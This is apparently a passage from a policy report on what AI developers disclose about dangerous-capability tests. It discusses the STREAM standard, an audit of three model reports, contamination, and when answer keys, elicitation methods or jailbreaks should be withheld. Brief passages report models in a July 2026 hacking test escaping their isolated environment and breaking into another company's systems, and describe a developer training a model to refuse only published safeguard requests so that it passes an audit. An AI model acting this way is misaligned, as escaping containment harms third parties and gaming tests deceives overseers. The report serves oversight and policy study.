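| Group | Criteria | What the model report should tell readers |
|---|---|---|
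| Threat relevance | 3 | Who might misuse the model and how; which scores would suggest that it is or isn't dangerous; a sample question and answer |
| Test construction and scoring | 9 | The number and format of the questions; who wrote and checked the marking criteria; how people or software marked the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact version of the model; which safeguards were on; the prompts, tools and other techniques |
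| Model performance | 3 | A typical or best score; the uncertainty and the number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Who the human participants were, how they took the test and what they scored; or why there were none, and another comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk; what would have overturned it; how near-future models might perform; how long staff had to interpret the results before release; any notable disagreements |

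A developer earns one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies, and none for the rest. The information has to be in the model report. If a benchmark's paper includes human experts' scores but the model report does not repeat them, the developer gets no credit for them. Developers can leave out dangerous details without penalty if an independent party that has seen them vouches that the criterion is met.

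McCaslin and colleagues illustrate each criterion with invented examples. In one, a developer worries about a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science education who want to make a dangerous pathogen. Before testing the model on multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems, the developer declares that a score below 60%, which is what science undergraduates achieve, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill. A higher score would be only weak evidence that the model has that skill, because picking the right answer from a list is much easier than helping someone at a laboratory bench. Without this explanation, a reader might take a score of 70% as proof that the model is dangerous, or a score of 50% as a near miss.

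The criteria on interpretation go beyond scientific method by requiring a developer to disclose how much time its staff had to study the results before release, and whether anyone seriously disagreed about what the results meant. Both affect how far a reader should trust the conclusion. If staff had only a weekend to interpret a dozen tests, they could easily have missed a problem that the scores don't show.

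STREAM grades how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is, so a developer could get full marks for describing a useless test well. The description would at least let outside experts discover that the test was useless, but a high STREAM score is not a sign that a model is safe.

### An audit of three model reports

Reed and colleagues applied the STREAM standard to the model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed at the time, and some other developers had published too little to compare. All three auditors had helped write STREAM. To limit the effect of their own judgment, they had two people assess most of the tests independently, settled differences in a meeting and sent the results to the companies for objections. The reports came out between April and June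 2025, before STREAM existed, so the audit shows what the developers chose to disclose without STREAM to follow.

Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives, such as one set for human marking and another for automatic marking. The auditors counted 23 criteria, apparently by treating each set of alternatives as one. Sixteen of the 23 were at least partly met by at least one report on at least one test, and eight of those 16 were fully met by at least one report. No report even partly met the remaining seven of the 23.

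The figure of 16 combines the best reporting of all three developers across all their tests. Under STREAM's scoring, meeting eight criteria fully and eight partly would earn 12 points out of 23. A hypothetical report that matched the best of the three developers on every criterion would therefore get only about half marks, and the real reports did worse.

| Model report | Criteria at least partly met | Useful detail it included | Detail it left out |
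|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 11 of 20 on a test of laboratory procedures; 8 of 22 on long-form questions about biological risk | Expert scores on the virology test; a clear account of how OpenAI had changed the test of laboratory procedures | Labelled confidence intervals on the virology test |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 on any test | Expert scores on the virology test; a threshold for each benchmark | Labelled confidence intervals on the virology test; what its private questions about biological weapons required |
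| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 on any test | Labelled confidence intervals on the virology test | Expert scores on the virology test |

Much of the missing information was harmless. Confidence intervals, for example, would not help anyone make a virus. Some of the information was already public, including the number of questions in published benchmarks and the expert scores missing from Google's report, which Reed and colleagues took from published papers. Developers could have filled these gaps with a few more sentences, and for nearly every gap they could have followed a competitor's report.

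The seven criteria that no developer met are more mixed. They include publishing a sample question, fully describing the elicitation, and stating what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. Sample questions and elicitation methods could help an attacker, and Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may also see commercial value in their elicitation methods. But in a 2024 study of biological threats, OpenAI had already published a sample question with the sensitive words blacked out.

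Stating which results would have changed the conclusion seems much less dangerous. A developer could write that it would have treated the model as high-risk if the model had beaten human experts on three particular tests, and no attacker would learn anything useful. Anthropic came closest by publishing a threshold for each benchmark, but it did not directly explain how it would combine the results into a verdict. OpenAI uses "indicative thresholds" internally. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may reasonably prefer to weigh all the evidence together instead of following a rigid formula. They ask developers only to indicate in advance which results would cause concern, and developers could revise this later.

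The audit covers three reports from a single spring, and other reviewers might score some criteria differently. Because those reports were unusually detailed, typical reporting at the time was probably worse.

### How the format of a test hid an improvement

A single detail of method can change scores substantially, as the virology test from the first section shows. OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% when they had to pick a single right answer, but o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44% in SecureBio's recommended format, which requires every correct answer.

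Some simple arithmetic shows why the second format is better at separating models. Suppose that each question offers five statements, and that a model judges each one independently with the same accuracy, *p*. It gets the question right only if it judges all five correctly:

Score = *p*⁵

A score of 35% then corresponds to an accuracy of about 81% on each statement, and a score of 44% to about 85%. An improvement of four points on single statements becomes nine points on the test. Guessing also helps much less. A model that guessed at random would get 20% of the questions right if it had to choose one answer from five, but only about 3% if it had to judge all five statements. (The real test need not have five statements per question, and a model's errors are unlikely to be independent, so these figures only illustrate the effect.)

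Reed and colleagues suspect that the models had reached the ceiling of the easier format. Flawed or ambiguous questions can hold even an excellent model well below 100%, so a score of 59% could be the ceiling. The models could also have scored the same by chance. OpenAI's report gave no confidence intervals for this test, so readers could not tell how much the models' true performance might differ.

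SecureBio's recommendation came out after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have followed it. OpenAI had also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so its 59% is not directly comparable with SecureBio's 44%. Comparing o1 with o3 within each format is sounder. OpenAI stated which format it had used but did not explain how that choice might affect the results. For the test of laboratory procedures, it told readers that it had replaced multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. In a similar sentence about the virology test, OpenAI could have warned readers that equal scores did not necessarily mean equal ability.

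### Cyberattacks, fraud and newer models

The audit leaves out cyberattacks and fraud, as well as uplift studies and red-teaming in biology. McCaslin and colleagues think STREAM could be extended to cybersecurity fairly easily. The index doesn't show how much developers publish about cyberattacks or fraud, because it has never counted either separately. Under the 2023 and 2024 rules, a developer could get the point for intentional harm by testing for cyberattacks and disinformation but not fraud, and under the 2025 rules it could get the point without testing for any of the three.

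The UK AI Security Institute's cyberattack evaluations, described in the previous section, are an example of fuller reporting outside biology. The institute reported how many attempts each model made, how far it got and how long a person would need, and it explained the limits of its simulation. This covers much of what STREAM requires, and a developer could publish the same information about its own cyber tests.

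Most public evidence about fraud comes from academics and government researchers, and developers' promises do little to change that. OpenAI has promised to publish the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations for each category it tracks and its reasons for releasing a model. Since fraud is not one of those categories, OpenAI could keep this promise without publishing any results about scams. Anthropic has promised to release key information about its evaluations, "not including sensitive details". That exception is reasonable for the steps in making a pathogen, but it would be a weak reason to withhold the share of simulated victims that a model persuaded to send money.

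The index and the audit both cover models from the first half of 2025, and developers have released far more capable ones since. Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed over time, though they did not measure the trend. Safety commitments, however, may be getting weaker. According to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, gave no company more than a C+ in its latest AI Safety Index. Its evaluators accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier commitments. A company can promise less about when it would delay a release and still publish more about its tests. But weaker commitments make model reports more important, because outsiders who can no longer rely on the promises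 have to judge the danger from the published results.

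## Would publishing the details help attackers?

Developers often justify keeping test details private by arguing that publication would help people cause harm. That may be true of an answer key about virology but is hardly true of a confidence interval, so the argument has to be tested one detail at a time. A rough estimate makes the details comparable:

Expected added harm = malicious readers who would use the detail × rise in each one's chance of success × harm if one succeeds

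Publishing a detail helps attackers only to the extent that it adds to what they could already find or work out. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they have the capacity to apply it. Publication matters most for people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it themselves.

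An example with invented numbers shows how much the expected harm from publishing depends on that zone. Suppose 1,000 malicious people read an answer key about biological weapons. Nearly all of them lack the skill to use it, and five work for a government weapons programme and already know the answers. Another 20 have some laboratory training, and the key raises each one's chance of a successful attack by 1 in 10,000. If an attack would kill 100,000 people, publishing the key causes 20 × 1/10,000 × 100,000, or 200, expected deaths, all of them due to those 20 readers. If the crime were a £5,000 fraud instead, with the same 20 readers and the same increase in risk, the expected loss would be £10.

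Historically, few people seem to have been able to carry out a biological attack with published details but not without them. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to obtain and spread anthrax and botulinum toxin. The paper describes one biological attack by a terrorist group in the United States, and it needed little skill. In 1984 a cult contaminated salad bars with *Salmonella*, which made 751 people ill and killed nobody. But AI models may be increasing the number of people whom published details would help. If a model can explain a technical document to someone who could not have followed it alone, more readers can use whatever developers publish, so a detail that was safe to print in 2020 may not be safe now.

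### Scores and warnings

An overall score, such as a model's 44% on a virology test, contains no instructions. But it could attract people who had never thought of using a model to cause harm. This is the attention hazard described in the first section, and it would increase the number of malicious readers in the estimate.

The best-known evidence that this can happen is a 1999 memo by Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda. A reporter found it on a computer he had bought in Kabul. In the memo, Zawahiri told a colleague that they had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because their enemies kept expressing concern about how easily such weapons could be made. This is a direct statement from someone who wanted to cause mass deaths and had the means to try, but it is also one man's account of his own thinking. The warnings he described were general public statements with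 no technical content to redact, and they apparently gave the group an ambition without the ability to carry it out. According to Holtcamp, al-Qaeda is believed to have sought the means to make a biological weapon in the early 2000s and to have failed.

Shevlane and colleagues also warn that a striking test result could prompt a state to invest in new weapons. They compare this to the nuclear bomb in the 1940s, repeating a remark that the most valuable secret about the bomb was that it was possible. The comparison works best for surprising results. Leading developers now publicly list biological weapons and cyberattacks among the dangers of their models, so one more score on a familiar test gives a government little information that it couldn't find in any of their safety frameworks.

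A score may be more useful to an attacker when it shows which model would help most with an attack. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises against drawing attention to models that are especially good at producing harmful information and have inadequate safeguards. But it favours naming a model that is already public, so that outside security experts can help fix the problem. That seems right, since a determined attacker can try the public models in an afternoon.

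Zhang and colleagues faced this decision after finding that AI greatly improved novices' answers to biology questions. They acknowledged that publication created an attention hazard, because untrained people would learn from it that a model could supply expertise they lacked. They published anyway, arguing that concealment would obscure a fast-changing risk and hold back governance, training and access controls, but they left out operational and instructional detail and reported only aggregated results. Their reasoning fits the estimate well. Millions of people can already ask a model a biology question, so an attacker doesn't need a study to try it. But a government deciding whether to require stronger safeguards can't easily run its own study in time.

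### The toxic-molecule paper

A 2022 paper shows how difficult it is to warn about a misuse of AI without also giving attackers the idea. The Swiss government's Spiez Laboratory had invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to design drugs, to speak about how such software could be misused. To demonstrate, the company set its software to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours, the software produced 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted to be even more toxic.

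According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the company's scientists wondered whether running the program had already crossed an ethical line, and they decided not to narrow down the list or test any of the molecules. The published paper, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, also withheld details of the approach, although the journal's reviewers could see them. Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, says in slides with the same title that Spiez Laboratory approved the paper before submission, and that the editor and reviewers then cut details beyond those the scientists had already removed.

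Critics doubted that even the full details would have helped anyone much. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) objected that the world already has more than enough chemical weapons to choose from. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what is possible in theory may not work in practice. A later review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, notes that the demonstration showed how easily someone could redirect the software, but not that any of the new molecules was toxic.

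These objections make the second term of the estimate look small, because someone who wants to poison people already has a choice of known agents and would struggle instead with making and using one. The attention hazard remains, though. Ekins and his co-authors had used computers to design drugs for decades, and they wrote that the thought of misuse had never previously struck them. It was probably new to some of their readers too, and cutting the method could not keep it from them because the idea was the whole point of the paper.

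The idea was also new to people who could do something about it. Ekins's slides list talks to the White House and to international bodies concerned with chemical weapons, a phone call from the FBI, and inquiries from several parts of the US government. This is good evidence that the paper helped defenders, but it can't show that the help outweighed the harm, because an attacker who learnt something from the paper would not have disclosed it. Ekins still asks whether the work should have happened at all.

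### Questions and answer keys

The Frontier Model Forum recommends that public reports on benchmarks include one sample question, and suggests hiding specifics such as the name of a virus. A question redacted this way seems unlikely to help an attacker, provided someone with the right expertise has checked the redaction.

A full set of questions is more useful to an attacker, even without the answers. In a good test of practical virology, each question describes a problem that experts consider an obstacle. A novice can learn from the full set what can go wrong and what he needs to find out.

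One result from Zhang and colleagues suggests that such guidance may help considerably. In the long virology exercise, an expert-level design problem, novices without AI scored 58% when given the key scientific paper. The paper was already public, so the researchers spared participants only the work of finding it and recognising that it mattered. This is weak evidence, partly because no group attempted the exercise without the paper, but it is a reason not to assume that a detail is harmless just because every fact in it is available somewhere.

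Publishing a test's answer key adds to public knowledge, and how well people score without the key gives some idea of how much. On the Virology Capabilities Test, experts scored 22%, even with 15 to 30 minutes per question and access to any resource except AI and their colleagues. Publishing answers that experts can't find in half an hour does reveal new information, although the score exaggerates the difficulty a little because partly right answers got no credit. On a test of textbook knowledge, people with a search engine do well, so publishing the key would add almost nothing.

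An answer key adds less as models improve, since an attacker can put the questions to a model instead. In the same study, about 90% of the participants who used AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. But models get some answers wrong, and a novice often cannot tell which ones without an answer key written and checked by experts.

A reader could also make a model more dangerous by fine-tuning it on a published set of dangerous questions, as Shevlane and colleagues warn. How much this would achieve depends on the test. A few hundred multiple-choice questions contain only a few hundred facts, and a model trained on them might learn the answers without getting better at anything else. An automatically scored task seems more worrying, because a model can attempt it repeatedly and learn from its successes. A realistic simulation of a whole cyberattack could be useful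 for training, whereas one more hacking puzzle adds little to the many that are already public.

Even if a test is too small to train on, an attacker can use it to find out which model or prompt works best. With an answer key, a novice choosing between two models can measure them as a developer does, instead of relying only on his own judgment.

Test makers have made different choices about what to publish. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a benchmark of more than 3,600 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, was released publicly in 2024, answers included. It tries to make this safe by asking about knowledge that is related to dangerous work but not dangerous itself, and by leaving out sensitive questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, which is more practical, shares its questions with AI developers and selected researchers instead of posting them publicly.

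Both decisions make sense under the estimate, because the second test gives a skilled reader more that he could not find elsewhere. The drawback of WMDP's openness is that a high score is weaker evidence of danger, since a model can know a great deal of background biology and still be useless to someone whose experiment has failed. Neither decision is evidence of what attackers actually do with test questions, which nobody can observe. Both reflect careful experts' judgments of the risk, which could be wrong in either direction.

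### Elicitation methods

Elicitation methods are the most disputed detail. Testers use them to draw out the most a model can do, and criminals may be able to use them the same way. The Frontier Model Forum reports that many experts want developers to publish these methods, but that its discussions did not produce enough agreement to recommend doing so. It suggests publishing the number of hours testers spent or the general principle, such as giving the model tools, and sharing the rest only with trusted experts.

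Shevlane and colleagues offer a better way to divide the material. They urge particular caution about methods that required creativity, expert knowledge or slow experimentation. Attackers would struggle to reproduce these methods, so publishing them would raise their chance of success. They would think of turning on web search and taking the best of ten attempts without being told. But if a team of virologists spent three months writing examples to train the model on, publishing the examples would give attackers the results of that expert work.

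The novice study gives some reason to think that most people are not held back by ignorance of secret methods. On a test of molecular biology, AI models working alone scored 49%, while novices using AI scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, the figures were 61% and 42%. The researchers had given the models plain questions with no worked examples, so the novices could have done about as well by copying in the question and accepting the answer. Telling the public that testers used a standard prompt would not have changed much. Longer tasks may be different, because a model's success on them can depend heavily on the software around it.

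A model that testers have trained to be as dangerous as possible needs the strictest protection. Shevlane and colleagues distinguish between applying a standard method to an existing model and inventing a new way to make one more dangerous. They compare the second to "gain-of-function" research, in which virologists give a virus new abilities to study them. A developer can publish the score of a model trained this way but has no good reason to release the model itself.

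### Redacting the bird flu papers

The best-documented attempt to publish research with the dangerous parts removed involved gain-of-function experiments on H5N1 bird flu. In 2011, two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, submitted papers on these experiments to *Science* and *Nature*. The virus rarely infected people but had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Both teams had altered it so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for humans.

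Epstein (2025) recounts in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the US government then asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers. The board could not forbid publication, but in December 2011 it unanimously advised the journals to remove details that would let someone misuse the research. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* quotes the board's concern about whether malevolent people or governments could use this knowledge to cause a pandemic deadlier than the one of 1918.

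The journals and the researchers agreed to the cuts, but *Science* did so on the condition that the government produce a written plan for giving the missing details to every responsible scientist who needed them. Some did, because one argument for the research was that it could help laboratories watch for dangerous mutations in wild birds. The government did not produce one. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and reversed its advice, voting unanimously to publish one in full and 12 to 6 to publish the other. Both papers came out within months.

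Holtcamp gives two reasons for the reversal. The board had come to think the research was less dangerous than it first seemed, and it had found redaction unworkable. Ken Berns, a board member, told her that no good international mechanism existed for passing the details to people who needed them and that no agency was willing to take on the job.

There is no public record of anyone using either paper in an attack. People who favour full publication can cite this as evidence against a large risk, but it barely distinguishes a small risk from none, and even a small risk matters when the result could be a pandemic. If publication had created a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack every year, the probability of 14 years without one would still be 0.999¹⁴, or about 98.6%, compared with 100% if it had created no risk.

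The dispute shows that a redaction will fail if it cuts off people with a legitimate need for the material. An AI evaluation is easier to redact than the bird flu papers were, because fewer people need what is withheld. Influenza laboratories around the world might have needed the mutations. The answer key to a test of biological weapons knowledge is needed mainly by developers, government institutes and outside evaluators, and a developer could arrange access for them before it publishes.

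It was also too late to hide the work's existence, because Fouchier had already announced it at a conference. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, he called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Any attention hazard came from that remark and the headlines that followed, so the board's cuts would have protected only the method.

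American policy then shifted towards deciding what research to fund, partly because a finished manuscript is hard to contain. Evaluators can also act early by designing tests around a harmless virus or an invented computer network, so that they create less dangerous material and have less to redact.

### When publication helps defenders

So far the estimate has covered only the effect on attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication can also help defenders, and that the balance depends largely on whether a defence exists and how quickly it can spread. In computer security, publication often helps defenders more. When a researcher reveals a flaw in a program, the maker can usually write a fix and send it to users over the internet, and every computer that installs it is then safe from that attack.

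Publishing research on a pathogen differs from revealing a software flaw because defenders may have no quick way to respond. Scientists may need months or years to develop a vaccine, which factories then have to produce and health workers have to administer, and there may be no defence at all. An attacker who learns how to make a pathogen more dangerous can keep using that knowledge long after publication. Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers against simply borrowing the habits of computer security, because publishing AI research won't always favour defenders the way revealing software flaws often does.

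An earlier case falls between the two. In 2005, researchers wrote a paper on how a terrorist could poison the American milk supply with botulinum toxin, to show how to protect it. The US health department asked the journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, not to publish it. The journal published it anyway, arguing in an editorial that the public should know about the danger and that open science makes people safer. The defenders in this case were a limited number of dairy companies that could change how they handled milk, whereas no comparable group could have made everyone immune to a new strain of flu.

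Whether publishing an evaluation helps attackers depends as much on its subject as on its format. Results on cyberattacks can lead companies to repair their networks, and details about a particular flaw are much safer to publish once they have fixed it. Fraud has no complete fix, because it exploits human judgment, which can't be patched like software. But a transcript of a simulated scam would teach experienced gangs little, while banks, messaging services and potential victims could learn to recognise the approach. For biological weapons, defenders can learn from the score that they need stronger safeguards or better checks on DNA orders, but the answer key would help them very little with this.

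### Which details to withhold

The table gives the verdicts that the estimate and the cases support if danger is the only consideration.

| Part of the evaluation | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score and human baseline | Publish | Publish | Publish |
| One sample question | Publish with the dangerous specifics removed | Publish | Publish |
| Full question set | Publish if it covers textbook knowledge; withhold if it maps the practical obstacles | Publish ordinary exercises; withhold realistic simulations of whole attacks | Publish |
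| Answer key | Withhold unless ordinary searches turn up the answers | Publish for ordinary exercises | Publish, including the grading scale |
| Elicitation method | Publish the effort and general approach; withhold expert-written prompts and training data | Publish the general approach; withhold methods that took rare skill to develop | Publish, except for working jailbreaks |

What a developer publishes should depend partly on the model's results. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims its model *lacks* a dangerous ability. They have a good case, since the developer is asking the public to accept a reassuring claim, and an elicitation method that failed to produce anything dangerous is less useful to an attacker. But the answer key is just as hazardous to publish, because the correct answers don't depend on whether the model knew them.

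The conclusions about publishing full question sets and elicitation methods are the least certain, because nobody seems to have measured how much these materials help attackers. Researchers could measure this with an uplift study. They would give one group of vetted novices a model and the withheld questions, give another group only the model, and have both attempt a harmless version of the task. If the two groups did equally well, a developer would have much less reason to keep the questions secret. If the group with the questions did far better, the developer would have evidence for withholding them, a decision that now rests on expert judgment.

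## What other reasons do developers have for withholding?

The risk of misuse can justify withholding a virology answer key, but developers also withhold much that wouldn't help an attacker. They and the people who build their tests openly give other reasons: publication would spoil the test, expose unfixed weaknesses, help competitors, take too much time, or break a promise to a government. Critics also infer motives that companies have little reason to admit, mainly fear of lawsuits and bad publicity.

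### Contamination

Developers train models on text from the internet, so a test posted there can end up in the training data. A model may then score well because it remembers the answers. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare this to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by working through the questions and the other by seeing the answer key beforehand.

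A simple formula gives a feel for the size of the problem. It assumes that the model gets every memorised question right and does as well on the others as its real ability allows:

Reported score = share memorised + (1 − share memorised) × true score

A model with a true score of 40% would get 55% if it had memorised a quarter of the questions.

Leaks seem to be common. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Singh and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked test data for about half of the 31 models examined. It also cites a 2026 finding that leaks inflate scores more when more of the test has leaked and when the model is larger. Developers can't solve this just by deleting exact copies from the training data. Angulo and colleagues describe an experiment in which a fairly small model trained on reworded test questions reached the level of GPT-4.

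Contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is on a capability test, which at least errs on the side of caution. On a safeguard test it makes the model look safer, because a model trained on the published requests can learn to refuse those and little else. Shevlane and colleagues warn that a developer could do this deliberately to pass an audit, much as Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests. The case for private questions is therefore strongest for safeguard tests. The group, which included employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, recommends keeping some evaluations private for this reason.

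*MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of calculations in medical physics, combines several remedies. Every question carries a unique marker string, so developers can find and remove any document in their training data that contains it. This works only if developers search for the marker and whoever copied the question kept it. The researchers also keep 1,200 questions private and run them on a model when its developer asks. Anyone can practise on a separate public set. If the private questions leak, software can generate new ones from the same templates. This is easy for calculations, where only the numbers need to change, but it would be much harder for a question about why a cell culture died, which an expert has to write.

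Keeping the questions private is only a partial remedy. Angulo and colleagues distinguish five ways a model can get answers it should have had to work out, and a private test prevents one of them. The model may still have read the source an expert used to write the question, learnt how a predicted event turned out, or seen enough similar questions to recognise the pattern. *PentestEval* (2025), a hacking test, keeps its target systems and answers unpublished but acknowledges that public records describe some of the same software flaws.

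A model can even find the answers during the test, by searching the web or the computer it is running on. In July 2026, models taking a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into another company's systems. According to Angulo and colleagues, accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key.

Contamination justifies withholding questions and answers, but not the score, the number of questions, the human baseline or the way experts wrote the test, since a model can't pass by memorising any of these. Reed and colleagues add that a developer can publish one sample question and keep most of the benefit of a private test. Publishing one of the 33 questions in Anthropic's private set on biological weapons would have disclosed 3% of the test.

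A developer worried about contamination can also measure how much of each test appears in its training data and publish the result, though no developer in the 2025 transparency index did so adequately.

### Weaknesses that nobody has repaired

A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually follows coordinated disclosure. She tells the maker privately, gives it time to write a fix, and then publishes. If she published first, criminals could use the flaw against everyone who had the program. The same reasoning applies to jailbreaks. Anthropic has described in general terms the jailbreaks that American and British government testers found in its models, and says it is using them to improve its safeguards.

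The comparison with software fails when one repair is not enough. A jailbreak may work on several developers' models, and nobody can repair every copy of a model whose weights are public. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason for extra caution. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, tested eight models with public weights. It published its scoring rules, an overall grade for each model and average results for each broad type of attack, but withheld the prompts, templates and code. Because no repair can reach every copy of these models, MLCommons may have to withhold that material indefinitely.

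Maple and colleagues also point out that benchmark results are public claims about which systems are better, whereas a software flaw report describes a single defect. Readers therefore need enough evidence to judge the comparison. A developer that withholds a working jailbreak can still publish how often jailbreaks succeeded and, after fixing the weakness, how long testers took to find it.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) infers that developers may have a less respectable motive, a reluctance to publish stress test results that point to inadequate safeguards. Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer is reluctant to publish or is waiting until the safeguards are fixed. Software security researchers deal with the same problem by setting a deadline, after which they publish a flaw whether or not the maker has fixed it. An AI developer could set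 a similar deadline for itself.

### Competition

Bommasani and colleagues observed in 2023 that companies often claim that information about their models is proprietary or that sharing it would weaken their market position. In its technical report on GPT-4, for example, OpenAI openly declined to give the model's size, hardware or training method. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to publish reports on the risks of its models, with redactions to protect sensitive details such as its training methods and the organisations it works with.

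Trade secrets are mostly about how to build a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that companies sometimes need to limit disclosure to protect them, though it adds that this makes models harder for independent researchers to study. Trade secrecy may justify withholding some elicitation methods, because a technique that draws out dangerous abilities may also improve a product. But a competitor could not copy a model from its score on a virology test, let alone from the number of questions or the scores of human experts.

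Shevlane and colleagues worry that publishing the results themselves could lead competitors to rush their own releases and spend less time on safety. Models that do well on dangerous tasks tend to do well on other tasks too, so competitors could learn from an unreleased model's results that they are falling behind. This is a better argument for withholding than lost profit, because the harm would fall on the public.

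As a compromise, they suggest that developers could tell each other when a model has crossed a danger threshold, set the thresholds high enough to reveal little else, and share more once the model is released.

This argument is much weaker once a model is released. Competitors can then test the model themselves, and they learn more from the scores the developer usually advertises, in subjects such as mathematics and programming, than they would from a virology score. The concern lasts longer for models that a company uses only internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* notes that a developer could set off a race just by reporting how much computing power it gives its internal models, if competitors saw a sudden increase in the share going to AI research.

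### Lawsuits and headlines

Wan and colleagues infer that legal risk discourages companies from reporting dangers. Good results on capabilities help to sell a model, but a company that reports its risks may become more liable for them, and harmed customers may be more likely to sue. To win a negligence claim, a victim generally has to show that the company could have foreseen the harm. A model report stating that the model ran convincing scams in tests would help the victim show this.

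Some of Wan and colleagues' findings are consistent with developers withholding results for fear of lawsuits, though they don't show that this fear kept any particular result out of a model report. All 13 companies in the 2025 index published their terms of use, which can help a company defend itself in court, but only four reported risk tests at release. This is weak evidence, because terms of use are also much cheaper to write than evaluations are to run.

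Copyright is a closer parallel. Wan and colleagues think that lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of one case shows how expensive such lawsuits can be. Yet IBM got every available point for openness about how it built its model, including the data, and Wan and colleagues conclude that companies have a real choice about what they disclose.

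Withholding test results also protects a company less than it might seem to. In the United States, a court can order a company to hand over internal test results, so an unpublished result may still come out at trial. A company can avoid having a record only by not running the test, which would be the worst outcome for everyone else. Publishing the results may even help the company's defence, because it can argue that it warned its customers.

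Similarly, developers risk bad publicity by publishing their results. Suppose two developers run the same test and find that their models are equally dangerous, but only one publishes. Journalists can write only about the published results, so the other developer's model looks safer.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses outside evaluators who work within a developer, seems to recognise this fear. One option it describes is for the evaluators to publish only that a review took place, its purpose and its dates. The paper suggests that developers may be more willing to take part on these terms, but acknowledges that outsiders would learn nothing about the findings.

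A company may withhold a result because it fears lawsuits or bad press, but that fear doesn't justify the decision to the people at risk. At most, it justifies wording the result carefully, for example by explaining that a high score on a multiple-choice test does not mean the model can guide someone through making a weapon.

### Time and money

Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to take part in the 2025 index. Seven agreed to prepare a report, compared with 14 a year earlier. Another seven declined: 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies focused on business customers, and a third said its team was too busy. Wan and colleagues did not identify which company gave which reason. The request covered 100 indicators, including energy use and user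 privacy, so the refusals were not specific to tests for deliberate misuse.

The objection about business customers is hard to accept, because the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all focus on such customers. Wan and colleagues suggest that these customers demand more evidence because they take on some of a model's risks when they build the model into their products.

Lack of time is a more plausible reason. Companies had four weeks, or up to six on request, to collect the information from different teams and clear it for release. Some evaluations, such as the laboratory trial with novices, are also expensive to run.

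But cost can't explain the absence of facts that a developer already has, such as how many attempts the model made or whether its safeguards were on. Angulo and colleagues propose a form with only four fields to accompany each score, and they accept "unknown" as an answer. One field is the elicitation budget, which records how much effort testers put into getting the best out of the model. In their audit of 41 documents, which included 20 evaluation papers, only 13% of documents reported it. (The people who coded the documents often disagreed about how to apply the criteria, so the figure is rough.)

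Pressure to meet a release date can also lead developers to withhold evaluations. A company that has promised customers a model in June may not have the results of an uplift study until August. That justifies publishing the results late, but not withholding them. On release day, the company can list the unfinished tests and say when it will publish the results. Shevlane and colleagues advise developers not to make firm promises about release dates, and suggest that regulators or industry standards could require a minimum period for testing.

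### Contracts and state secrets

Sometimes a developer has promised another party to keep a detail private. For example, the supplier of a test may forbid the developer to publish the questions. In the 2025 index, Wan and colleagues generally gave a developer the point if a contract prohibited disclosure and the developer was clear about the obligation. This rule is sensible because readers at least know why the information is missing. However, a developer negotiates its own contracts and may have asked for the secrecy itself.

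State secrecy is harder to negotiate away. Much of the knowledge needed to judge whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon is classified, so a company can't write or mark such a test alone. Even marking the test could reveal classified information, because an official who says which of a model's answers are right confirms them.

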